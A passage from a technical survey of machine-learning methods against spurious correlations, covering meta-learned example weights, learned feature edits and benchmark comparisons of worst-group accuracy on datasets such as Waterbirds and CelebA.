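Lamparth and colleagues prove that measurements of this kind can't show whether a bias has been removed. Even if the true quality of every test answer is known, the same scores are compatible with a real fix, a shift to another shortcut or an overcorrection, depending on the policy that training starts from. They recommend using the corrected reward model to select answers or train at least two different policies, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery along with correctness. They surveyed 30 published methods and found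 that none had enough reported results to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another shortcut.

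## Meta-learning methods

Inverse-frequency weighting, LISA's pairing and background swaps all follow rules fixed before training. A meta-learning method adjusts its rule during training, based on how well the resulting model does on a second dataset. This can remove the need to label the spurious attribute in the training set, but the result then depends on the second dataset, which is usually small.

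### Two nested problems

Let θ be the parameters of the model and φ whatever the method is free to adjust. The inner problem is ordinary training with φ held fixed. The outer problem chooses φ by the loss of the trained model on the second dataset:

$$\theta^*(\varphi)=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta,\varphi),\qquad \varphi^*=\arg\min_\varphi L_{\text{out}}\big(\theta^*(\varphi)\big)$$

Tuning a setting by hand on validation data also has this structure. Meta-learning computes the gradient of the outer loss with respect to φ, so it can adjust thousands of numbers, while a manual search tries a few values of each. The exact gradient takes a lot of computation because it requires differentiating through the entire inner training run, so most methods differentiate through only one or a few steps.

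To keep a model from relying on shortcuts, some methods learn a weight for each training example, others rebuild the training tasks as the model changes, and others learn edits to the examples' features.

### Learned example weights

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, 2018) give each training example a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and look for the weights that lead to the lowest loss on a small, clean validation set. Solving this fully would mean training a network for every candidate set of weights, so they instead choose new weights for each batch by estimating how the weights would affect validation loss after one training step.

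Let *f<sub>i</sub>* be the loss on training example *i* and *F* the average validation loss. If the examples have weights ε<sub>i</sub>, one gradient step of size α leads to

$$\theta'(\varepsilon)=\theta-\alpha\sum_i\varepsilon_i\nabla f_i(\theta)$$

By the chain rule, raising ε<sub>i</sub> slightly from zero changes the validation loss at the rate

$$\frac{\partial F(\theta')}{\partial\varepsilon_i}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\alpha\,\nabla F(\theta)^{\top}\nabla f_i(\theta)$$

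If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the example lowers the validation loss. If they point in opposite directions, it raises the loss, and the example gets no weight. Rescaling the weights so that they add up to one gives

$$w_i=\frac{\max\big(\nabla F^{\top}\nabla f_i,\,0\big)}{\sum_j\max\big(\nabla F^{\top}\nabla f_j,\,0\big)}$$

An example therefore counts in proportion to how far its gradient agrees with the validation gradient.

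In the two-number example, a logistic model with a weight of 0 on the core and 1 on the shortcut scores inputs by the shortcut alone, although training can change both weights. Its loss gradient on an input *x* is −*p t x*, where *t* is +1 for label 1 and −1 for label 0, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. On balanced validation data, the average gradient is (−0.50, 0.23).

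| Training example | Label | *p* | Gradient | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), bias-aligned | 1 | 0.27 | (−0.27, −0.27) | 0.07 |
| (1, −1), bias-conflicting | 1 | 0.73 | (−0.73, 0.73) | 0.53 |
| (1, 1), mislabelled | 0 | 0.73 | (0.73, 0.73) | −0.20 |

If a batch contains only the first two examples, the bias-conflicting one gets 88% of the weight and the bias-aligned one 12%. The mislabelled example gets no weight, although it has the same loss as the bias-conflicting one. JTT and Learning from Failure, which use errors or losses to decide which examples to emphasise, would emphasise both the mislabelled and the bias-conflicting example.

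In a more typical batch, with 95 bias-aligned and 5 bias-conflicting examples, the learned weights give the five rare examples 28% of the total weight, while inverse-frequency weights would give them 50%. The bias-aligned examples keep most of the weight because they also contain the core feature, so training on them still lowers the validation loss. The next step would raise the model's shortcut weight by 0.22 (in units of the step size) with equal example weights, lower it by 0.01 with the learned weights, and lower it by 0.23 with inverse-frequency weights. When the groups are known, inverse-frequency weights therefore correct this model faster.

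Ren and colleagues tested class imbalance and label noise, not spurious correlations. In telling 4s from 9s, ten balanced validation images were enough to keep the increase in error to about 2 percentage points at an imbalance of 200 to 1. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, learned weights reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for ordinary training. However, random weights reached 86.1%, so nearly all of that gain seems to come from regularisation.

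The learned weights mattered more when all the flipped labels went to a single class. They reached 86.7%, compared with 69.5% for random weights. But stopping an ordinary network early and fine-tuning it on the same 100 clean images gave 85.2%.

*Improving Generalization via Meta-Learning on Hard Samples* (2024) points out that the need for clean validation data limits such methods in practice, and mentions a later method that generates a substitute for that data. Shu and colleagues' variant learns a smooth function that turns an example's loss into a weight. A function of the loss alone has fewer parameters to overfit, but it can't distinguish between the last two rows of the table above. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats this variant and the method of Ren and colleagues as one framework.

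### Looking further than one step

A single step ahead says little about how the rest of training would respond to a changed weight. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, solve this by learning weights only for last-layer retraining. Their method, GSR, works as follows:

1. Hold out a tenth of the training set, and train the network on the rest with ERM.
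2. Freeze the features, and fit a new last layer to the held-out tenth with equal weights and an ℓ<sub>2</sub> penalty.
3. Calculate how a small change in each example's weight would alter the loss of the refitted layer on each group of a target set, which is half of the validation data.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce these losses, with more emphasis on groups that have a high loss, as in Group DRO.
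5. Refit the layer and repeat. Keep the version that does best on the other half of the validation data.

Step 3 can be exact because the penalised last-layer problem has a single solution θ\*. The rate of change is

$$\frac{\partial F(\theta^*)}{\partial w_i}=-\nabla F(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla f_i(\theta^*)$$

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. Dropping *H*<sup>−1</sup> gives back the agreement rule.

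In the two-number example, 95% of the examples lie along the direction (1, 1), so the loss curves 19 times as sharply in that direction as along (1, −1). For the model above, the extra matrix *H*<sup>−1</sup> would therefore raise the pull of a bias-conflicting example, relative to a bias-aligned one, from about 7 to about 140. One more bias-aligned example would hardly change the refitted model, because the data already contain so many. These numbers are only an illustration, since the formula strictly applies only to a fully fitted model.

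Qiao and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies. MAPLE, from *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (2023), uses the one-step rule and trains the whole network.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| MAPLE | 91.7% | 88.0% | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| GSR without *H*<sup>−1</sup> | 87.5% | 86.3% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
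| GSR | 92.9% | 87.0% | 78.5% | 71.7% |
| Last-layer retraining on balanced data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

GSR beats balanced last-layer retraining by an average of 1.0 points with the same attribute labels. The gain comes from the two text datasets, and GSR does slightly worse on CelebA. In its best models, the groups had unequal total weights, and the weights varied widely within each group.

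That variation is useful when labels are wrong. When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the class labels in the held-out tenth, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because the method gave nearly all the mislabelled rare examples weights close to zero. A fixed group weight would have counted the mislabelled examples as much as the correct ones. The target set stayed clean in this test, so the method still needs careful labelling, but for a smaller dataset.

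Learned weights can also improve on fixed ones when every label is right. Equal total weight for each group makes the training loss match the test loss on average, but it also makes the model depend heavily on a few examples. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, work out the best compromise for linear regression with two groups that differ only by a constant *a* in the outcome. If the small group makes up a share *p*<sub>tr</sub> of the training data and *p*<sub>te</sub> of the test data, its share of the total weight should be

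$$p^*=\frac{p_{\text{te}}+\eta\,p_{\text{tr}}}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,a^2\,p_{\text{tr}}(1-p_{\text{tr}})}$$

with *n* training examples, *d* features and noise variance σ². Suppose the group's share is 5% in training and 50% in testing, with 50 features and both σ² and *a* equal to 1. Its best share of the weight is then about 46% with 10,000 examples and 27% with 1,000.

Holstege and colleagues used an outer loop to learn group weights for five existing methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, retraining only the last layer. The accuracy measure they optimised rose in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset by a statistically significant amount at the lenient 10% level. The rise exceeded 1 point in only five combinations, and the largest was 5.6 points. The gains were clearest on Waterbirds, which has the smallest minority groups.

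### Tasks with changing shortcuts

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Spuriousness-Aware Meta-Learning for Learning Robust Classifiers*, use no attribute labels at all, even for validation. Their method, SPUME, trains the network on many small tasks. Each has a support set, which plays the part of training data, and a query set, which plays the part of test data:

1. A pretrained vision-language model writes a caption for every training picture. Each noun or adjective that occurs at least ten times becomes a candidate attribute.
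2. Each pair of class and attribute gets a score for how much the network's accuracy on that class depends on the attribute.
3. For each class, draw two attributes, favouring high scores. Put ten pictures that have only the first attribute in the support set, and ten that have only the second in the query set.
4. Average the features of each class in the support set, and classify the query pictures by which average they most resemble.
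5. Update the network to reduce the loss on the query set. Recompute the scores after each pass.

Step 4 is the inner problem, and it needs no gradient steps because the classifier consists only of the class averages. The score in step 2 is

$$\tanh\left|\log\frac{\text{accuracy with the attribute}}{\text{accuracy without it}}\right|$$

If the network recognises 60% of landbirds in pictures captioned "ocean" and 95% of other landbirds, the score is 0.43. If the first figure were 90%, the score would be 0.05.

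Suppose the support set shows landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and the query set swaps the backgrounds. If the network's features describe the background, the average of the landbird features represents land, and the network mislabels every query picture. It can reduce the query loss only by making its features describe the bird.

SPUME draws the attributes separately for each class, so not every task reverses the shortcut in this way. If land and water were the only attributes, both classes would share a background in half of the tasks and switch to the other one together. The background can't distinguish the classes in these tasks, so relying on the shortcut doesn't help there either.

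With captions from the model BLIP, SPUME reached 85.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA, compared with 66.4% and 45.7% for ERM and 62.5% and 40.6% for JTT. The comparison favours SPUME because it used average accuracy over groups inferred from the captions to select its final model, while the other methods used overall validation accuracy, which is known to hurt JTT badly.

The ablations on Waterbirds show where the gain comes from:

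| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 66.4% |
| ERM with the similarity-based classifier | 75.5% |
| Random tasks | 78.7% |
| Tasks built from attributes, all equally likely | 85.1% |
| Tasks built from attributes, by score | 85.7% |

Almost half of the total gain comes from changing the type of classifier. Building tasks from attributes adds 6.4 points over random tasks, while the scores add less than 1. These tasks also resample the data, since a task that uses "forest" and "lake" contains ten waterbirds with each attribute, however rare waterbirds with "forest" are. Zheng and colleagues didn't train an ordinary classifier on the same samples, so resampling could account for part of the 6.4 points.

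SPUME also weakened some shortcuts and strengthened others. On CelebA, a few attributes with low scores before training had high scores afterwards.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, get their outer data by active learning, in which a model selects unlabelled examples for people to label. The usual practice is to add the new examples to the training set, where a large network can simply memorise them. Their method, CAML, keeps each new batch separate and measures the loss on it after one step of training on the old data. With *L*<sub>old</sub> and *L*<sub>new</sub> for the two average losses, the objective in the first round is

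$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta)+L_{\text{new}}\big(\theta-\eta\nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big)\;\approx\;L_{\text{old}}+L_{\text{new}}-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}^{\top}\nabla L_{\text{old}}$$

The last term is the same gradient agreement that Ren and colleagues use to weight each example. CAML instead changes the model so that the old and new gradients agree more. In later rounds, the inner step follows the whole objective built up so far.

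Chew and Wang started with 4,500 labelled examples and added five batches of 100. When they chose the batches with BADGE, a standard selection rule, accuracy on bias-conflicting Waterbirds pictures was 69.0% with CAML and 39.1% with the usual practice. On CivilComments, the scores were 62.7% and 40.3%. By the fifth batch, each training step takes six forward and backward passes.

Reweighting probably explains part of this. The objective adds up averages, so a new example counts 45 times as much as an old one, even without the agreement term. The comparison doesn't include a model that only gives the new examples this extra weight. However, CAML still gained 14 points on Waterbirds with random batches, which is hard to explain by weight alone unless those batches contained more rare examples than the original data.

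### Learned edits to features

Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, combine augmentation with meta-learning. HSFM changes the features that a frozen ERM network computes for its training pictures, and learns the changes from their effect on the last layer:

1. Pick a support set with equal numbers of each class (16 pictures per class on Waterbirds), and compute its features.
2. Find the validation pictures of each class with the highest loss. These form the hard set.
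3. Inner loop: train the last layer on the support features for a few steps, typically 10 or 15.
4. Outer loop: measure the loss of this layer on the hard set, and change the support features in the direction that reduces it.
5. After several such changes, update the last layer for real, find the new hard set and repeat.

If *H* now stands for the support features and *W*′(*H*) for the last layer after the inner loop, step 4 is

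$$H\leftarrow H-\eta\,\nabla_H L_{\text{hard}}\big(W'(H)\big)$$

The two-number example illustrates this edit with a model that scores by the shortcut alone and a hard set of bias-conflicting examples. Training on the support example (1, 1) moves the model's weights in the direction (1, 1), but the loss on the hard set falls fastest in the direction (1, −1). The outer step therefore changes the support example to something like (1.1, 0.9), raising the core number and lowering the shortcut number. In Waterbirds, this would make a waterbird on water slightly more like a waterbird on land.

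Yazdan Parast and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used a diffusion model to turn edited features back into pictures. Landbirds moved from land to water, and blond women became blond men. To make such a change, LISA needs a real example with the other attribute to mix in, and HSFM doesn't. But HSFM doesn't constrain the edited features to stay close to those of a possible picture.

The worst-group results are as follows, with the other methods' scores taken from earlier papers:

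| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Dominoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.6% | 30.6% | 64.1% | 78.6% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 66.0% | – |
| LISA | 89.2% | 89.3% | 59.8% | – |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.3% | 88.3% | 72.8% | 90.0% |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% | – |
| HSFM | 93.1% | 89.2% | 77.2% | 90.4% |

HSFM leads last-layer retraining by less than 1 point on every dataset except MetaShift. The CelebA column is hard to interpret because HSFM was trained on a class-balanced subset of about 48,500 faces, while the scores for LISA and Group DRO match those published for the full dataset. CelebA's smallest test group also has only 180 faces, which gives a standard error of over 2 points.

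On Waterbirds, HSFM worked well with ten or more inner steps and much worse with one or five, so the one-step shortcut that makes learned weights feasible to compute would not be enough here. HSFM trains only the last layer, which keeps the extra steps practical.

The main methods differ widely in cost and in the data they need:

| Method | Data for the outer loop | Attribute labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
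| Ren and colleagues | Small, clean, balanced validation set | None, if the set is already balanced | About 3 times ordinary training |
| GSR | Half of the validation set | On all validation data | ERM, then repeated refits of the last layer |
| SPUME | Training pictures with captions | None | About the same as ERM, plus captioning |
| HSFM | Hardest validation pictures | On validation data, to select the model | ERM, then 1.4 minutes on Waterbirds and 3.0 on CelebA |

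For comparison, Yazdan Parast and colleagues report that last-layer retraining takes 4 minutes on Waterbirds, JTT takes 58 minutes, and generating the images for Diffusion Driven Balancing takes about an hour.

### Overfitting the outer data

An outer loop can overfit a small validation set, just as ordinary training can memorise a small group. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, and CelebA's has 182 blond men. *Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* argues that the risk is low because there are far fewer example weights than network parameters. For instance, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while a ResNet-18 has 11.4 million parameters.

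That argument fails when only the last layer is trainable. On CelebA, GSR learns about 16,000 example weights for a layer with about 4,000 parameters. Qiao and colleagues found that the weights easily overfit the target set on this dataset when they also used that set to select the model, so they split the validation set in two.

Learning one weight per group is safer, but a small validation set can still reduce its benefit. When Holstege and colleagues shrank the CelebA training and validation sets together, the benefit of learned weights grew until about 10% of the data remained. It was smaller at 5%, probably because the validation set had become too small to guide the weights.

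Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, prove a bound that describes this risk. Learning *k* settings on validation data adds an error term of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\log\rho}{n_{\min}}}$$

where *n*<sub>min</sub> is the size of the smallest validation group and ρ measures how strongly the trained model reacts to the settings. For two settings and 133 pictures, the square root of *k*/*n*<sub>min</sub> is 0.12. For the roughly 480 weights that GSR learns on Waterbirds, guided by about 66 waterbirds on land, it is 2.7, and a bound of this form then guarantees nothing. GSR's good results must depend on something the bound leaves out, such as the limited range of classifiers that a regularised last layer can produce.

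HSFM has even more freedom on Waterbirds, where it adjusts about 65,000 feature values using at most 128 hard pictures. Its test scores show no obvious harm from this, perhaps because the edits can affect the classifier only through a few steps of last-layer training. HSFM is weaker on MetaShift, where the validation set has only 34 cats and 47 dogs. Both counts are below HSFM's target of 64 hard pictures per class, so the "hard" set is the whole validation set. HSFM still beats last-layer retraining there, but not the image-editing methods.

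Shen and colleagues also tested whether learned settings beat a grid search. They used Group DRO and an extension that guards against changes within a group, and made the test harder by changing the rare groups. In CelebA, for example, blond men wore glasses only in the test set. Group DRO reached 59.2% worst-group accuracy, the extension 72.4%, and the version with learned settings 82.8%. A grid search over the same settings within their framework reached 82.1%, and the difference from the learned settings is well within the variation between runs. The framework also trains the network's feature layers on the validation data, which the ordinary versions use only for tuning. This probably explains more of the improvement than the learned settings do.

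## Comparisons under the same conditions

Most of the scores so far come from papers that tested a new method against baselines, often with baseline numbers copied from earlier work. A few studies have rerun different kinds of methods under the same conditions. In those studies, the differences between the better methods' scores are usually smaller than the difference between two papers' scores for the same method.

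### Why scores from separate papers can't be ranked

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 78.6% in Yang et al.'s results to 91.6% in Yadav et al.'s table. LISA's scores vary less, from 88.7% to 89.2%. LISA therefore beats Group DRO by 10 points or loses to it by more than 2, depending on which Group DRO score is used.

Part of the difference comes from how many settings the researchers tried for each method, when they stopped training, how many runs they averaged and whether they used attribute labels to choose the final model. Idrissi and colleagues tried about three times as many settings per method as Yang and colleagues.

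The choice of pretrained network can affect worst-group accuracy as much as the choice of method. With ERM and no attribute labels, Yang and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on CivilComments of 65.6% for BERT, 51.8% for DistilBERT and 14.7% for GPT-2. Yao and colleagues used DistilBERT, which probably explains much of their low ERM baseline. On Waterbirds with attribute labels for model selection, an ERM vision transformer scored 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million ImageNet images and 82.7% after pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram images. The second score is higher than Group DRO's in the same benchmark. More images don't always help, since two CLIP versions pretrained on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images scored about 40%.

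Comparing scores across papers can be misleading even when the dataset has the same name, because the papers may use different versions of it. NICO++ contains photographs of objects in settings such as grass, rock and water. On the version Yadav and colleagues used, last-layer retraining reached 87.3%, almost the best score in their table. Yang and colleagues used 60 classes and removed some combinations of class and setting from training. On their version, last-layer retraining reached 23.7%, well below ERM's 37.6%.

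The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that researchers developed many of these methods separately, under different names and with slightly different assumptions, so they often didn't compare them with the closest alternatives.

### A benchmark of 20 methods

Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, X-rays and clinical notes. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best one with three random seeds.

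They distinguish several reasons why a group can do badly. If an input consists of core features *x*<sub>core</sub> and an attribute *a*, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the evidence from the core, the second is what the attribute adds, and the third is how common the class is. In the noisy two-number example, the core multiplies the odds in favour of its label by 9 (90% against 10%) and the shortcut multiplies them by 19 (95% against 5%), so the prediction follows the shortcut when the two disagree.

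A spurious correlation distorts the second factor, and class imbalance distorts the third. The other two problems are attribute values that are rare in training and attribute values that are missing from it. Of the 12 datasets, only Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and CXRMultisite, a combined X-ray dataset, have a marked spurious correlation by the reported measures, so an average over all 12 is only weak evidence about shortcuts.

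The next table gives worst-group accuracy when every training and validation example has an attribute label. Yang and colleagues selected the models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set, so the table shows the best each method can do rather than what a user should expect.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | CivilComments | MultiNLI | ImageNetBG | Mean of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
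| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% | 63.7% | 66.8% | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| Ordinary mixup | 78.2% | 57.8% | 81.0% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 82.4% | 62.0% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 86.5% | 84.1% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 76.1% | 69.5% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% | 70.6% | 76.0% | 78.2% | 69.6% |
| Resampling | 77.7% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| Reweighting | 86.9% | 89.7% | 85.6% | 72.5% | 68.8% | 81.0% | 70.8% |
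| JTT | 72.0% | 70.0% | 83.6% | 64.3% | 69.1% | 80.5% | 64.2% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.2% | 53.0% | 73.1% | 51.0% | 63.6% | 76.7% | 55.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0% | 90.4% | 85.4% | 69.6% | 68.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |

LISA clearly beats ERM and ordinary mixup on most of these datasets, but it doesn't clearly beat the simple balancing methods. On CivilComments it leads resampling by 0.4 points, which is about as much as results vary between runs. On Waterbirds it leads resampling by 11 points but reweighting by only 1.8. On the three shortcut datasets in the table, last-layer retraining averages 88.9%, reweighting 87.4%, LISA 86.4% and Group DRO 84.4%.

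ImageNetBG tests whether a network trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures can recognise objects on unfamiliar backgrounds. The dataset has no attribute labels, so LISA can't choose pairs by background, and its score is 4.9 points below ERM's. The reason is unclear, since random mixup scored slightly above ERM.

The 12-dataset means are less reliable than they appear, because the entries for three datasets don't match the worst-group accuracies in the detailed results. For hospital notes (MIMICNotes), ERM's entry in the mean is 83.1%, but its worst-group accuracy is 18.7%. For CXRMultisite, the entry is 50.1% and the worst-group accuracy is 0.0%. For Living17, a set of animal pictures, the entry is ERM's average accuracy of 28.2%, while accuracy on its worst class is 8.7%. Over the nine datasets where the two sets of results agree, reweighting (74.9%), LISA (74.6%), Group DRO (73.9%) and resampling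 (73.8%) have nearly the same mean.

None of the methods solves CXRMultisite, a pneumonia detection task in which 90% of the patients with pneumonia come from one hospital and 90% of the healthy patients come from another. ERM and LISA both reach 98.3% average accuracy but 0.0% on the worst group, and their other scores match those of a classifier that labels every patient healthy. The highest worst-group accuracy of any method is 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points.

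The benchmark also tested which part of the network needs balanced data. Yang and colleagues balanced the data for either the feature layers or the final classifier, and compared the results with ERM:

| Dominant problem | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 points | +8.1 points |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Rare attribute values | +1.1 | 0.0 |
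| Missing attribute values | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For shortcuts, all the gain came from the classifier, which supports the case for last-layer retraining. Neither kind of balancing helped with attribute values missing from training. Adding pictures with new backgrounds could help there, but the benchmark includes no image-editing methods. It also leaves out meta-learning and methods such as SelecMix that infer which pairs to blend.

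### Results with fewer attribute labels

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with attribute labels only on the validation data, and then with none. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy with labels on both sets, then on validation data only, then on neither:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 / 69.1 / 69.1% | 62.6 / 57.6 / 57.6% |
| LISA | 88.7 / 78.2 / 77.5% | 86.5 / 57.8 / 57.8% |
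| Group DRO | 78.6 / 73.1 / 73.1% | 89.0 / 78.5 / 68.3% |
| Resampling | 77.7 / 70.0 / 70.0% | 87.4 / 82.2 / 74.1% |
| JTT | 72.0 / 71.0 / 71.2% | 70.0 / 66.0 / 48.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0 / 89.0 / 89.0% | 90.4 / 86.3 / 73.7% |

Without training attributes, methods that normally use groups must treat each class as a group. Group DRO then concentrates on the harder class, and resampling balances the classes. This is still useful on CelebA, where few people are blond. LISA is affected more, because its same-label rule needs pairs with different attributes, which cannot be identified. Its other rule can only require different labels. The benchmark's version of LISA uses ordinary mixup in this case.

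Without attribute labels, LISA and mixup both average 60.0% worst-group accuracy over all 12 datasets, while ERM averages 59.9%, Group DRO 64.5% and last-layer retraining 66.2%. Most of Group DRO's lead over ERM comes from one dataset, the chest X-rays of CheXpert, where it reached 74.7% and ERM 41.7%. Only about a tenth of the X-rays in CheXpert belong to the rarer class.

The fallback to random pairs may understate what pair selection can do without attributes. According to the theorem of Teney and colleagues, always pairing examples from different classes would at least have balanced the classes, a benefit that random pairs lack. The other methods' gains on CheXpert came from this kind of balancing.

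Losing validation labels matters much more on some datasets than on others. On average over the benchmark, it lowered scores by less than 2 points when Yang and colleagues chose models by worst-class accuracy. Scores barely changed on Waterbirds, but on CelebA they fell by 10.2 points for Group DRO, 12.6 for last-layer retraining and 17.7 for JTT.

The make-up of the validation sets probably explains the difference. Men are about 6% of the blond faces in CelebA, so if accuracy on blond men falls from 90% to 50%, accuracy on the blond class falls by about 2.4 points. Half the waterbirds in the Waterbirds validation set are on land, so the same fall in accuracy on them would lower accuracy on the waterbird class by 20 points. Worst-class accuracy can therefore reveal a failing group only if that group makes up a fair share of its class.

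It is still the best available rule when there are no attribute labels. Across all 12 datasets, it lost an average of 2.4 points compared with the best possible stopping point, the smallest loss among the 14 rules that Yang and colleagues tested. Choosing by accuracy averaged over the classes lost 3.4 points, and choosing the model with the best-calibrated confidence lost 17.9.

### Precision and calibration

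Yang and colleagues describe the conflict between worst-group accuracy and precision (the share of the model's predictions for a class that are correct) as a fundamental trade-off. Their detailed results show it on CelebA and CheXpert but not on Waterbirds. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy and then the lowest precision of any class:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
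| ERM | 69.1 / 60.7% | 62.6 / 76.4% | 50.2 / 37.6% |
| LISA | 88.7 / 79.5% | 86.5 / 65.1% | 75.6 / 28.8% |
| Group DRO | 78.6 / 70.9% | 89.0 / 61.5% | 74.5 / 28.3% |
| Reweighting | 86.9 / 77.5% | 89.7 / 63.2% | 75.7 / 28.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0 / 77.5% | 90.4 / 63.2% | 71.7 / 27.6% |

On Waterbirds, the remedies seem to make the classifier better at telling the birds apart. LISA, for example, raised the area under the ROC curve from 91.0% to 97.0%. On CelebA this area hardly changed (98.4% for ERM and 98.5% for LISA), so LISA seems mostly to have made the network more likely to predict "blond", which correctly labels more blond men but mislabels more people with other hair colours. However, blond men are too few to affect the overall curve much, so the network may also have become better at distinguishing their hair colour.

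In CheXpert, the model predicts whether an X-ray has no abnormal finding. About 100 of every 1,000 X-rays belong to the rarer class. The reported averages imply that ERM finds roughly 55 of these and raises 86 false alarms, while LISA finds about 80 and raises 187. If "no finding" is the rarer class, which is likely among hospital patients, the false alarms are people the model wrongly declares healthy.

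Calibration follows the same pattern. When LISA replaced ERM, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 8.6 to 21.5 points on CheXpert and from 3.3 to 7.7 on CelebA, but fell from 12.9 to 5.4 on Waterbirds. A user who relies on the model's probabilities, and not just its answers, would have to recalibrate it on CheXpert and CelebA.

### Newer comparisons

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* takes its baseline scores for ERM, Group DRO, LISA and resampling from Yang and colleagues on every dataset except Colored MNIST. Only the Colored MNIST results, where LISA's performance collapsed at 99% alignment, add new evidence about these methods.

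The tables show how much copied numbers can overstate a method's performance. They include PDE, which starts with balanced data and gradually adds the rest, and ElRep, which penalises large values in the network's last features. The Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments scores come from the papers that introduced these methods, while the other results are reruns. ERM's scores are also copied, except on Colored MNIST.

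| Dataset | Source of the PDE and ElRep scores | ERM | PDE | ElRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Own papers | 69.1% | 90.3% | 88.8% |
| CelebA | Own papers | 62.6% | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| CivilComments | Own papers | 63.7% | 71.5% | 70.5% |
| MetaShift | Rerun | 82.6% | 78.1% | 72.1% |
| MultiNLI | Rerun | 66.8% | 65.8% | 66.8% |
| Colored MNIST, 80% aligned | Rerun | 30.9% | 72.9% | 46.5% |

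Both methods easily beat ERM wherever the scores come from their own papers, but neither beats it on MetaShift or MultiNLI. This may be partly because MetaShift's shortcut is mild and leaves little room for improvement.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, reran several older methods with the same optimiser and three seeds, always keeping the model from the end of training. The comparison includes Alavi's own method, PEEL, which edits a suspected shortcut in the training pictures and trains the network to give the same answer before and after the edit. In the "exact" version, the edits use the known parts used to build the dataset's pictures. In the "generated" version, a language model produces guesses about the shortcut from the network's mistakes, and an image generator makes the edits.

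| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
| JTT | 80.6% | 71.2% | 49.8% | 53.7% | 26.6% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |
| PEEL, exact edits | 94.0% | 94.1% | – | – | – |
| PEEL, generated edits | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |

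Exact edits beat last-layer retraining by 1.8 points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on UrbanCars, without using attribute labels. Generated edits did far worse on both datasets. They rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the automatic checks changed the type of background. Other editing methods reported over 92% on Waterbirds with generated or automatically cut-out pictures, so the poor results may be due more to Alavi's editor than to generated edits in general.

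On CelebA, the generated edits didn't help at all. The automatic checks removed the edits that directly changed gender, and in two of three runs no edits remained. (The CelebA version also retrained only the last layer on a subset of 20,000 faces, so its score isn't fully comparable with the rest of the column.)

### Several shortcuts at once

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark considers only one attribute per dataset. Real pictures can contain several shortcuts, and weakening one can make a model rely more on another. Li and colleagues documented this in the 2023 paper *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, partly using UrbanCars, a dataset of car pictures in which the background and a second object are both shortcuts.

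Alavi gives a simple rule for when this happens in a linear model. A feature that agrees with the label in a share *p* of training examples gets a strength of

$$s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

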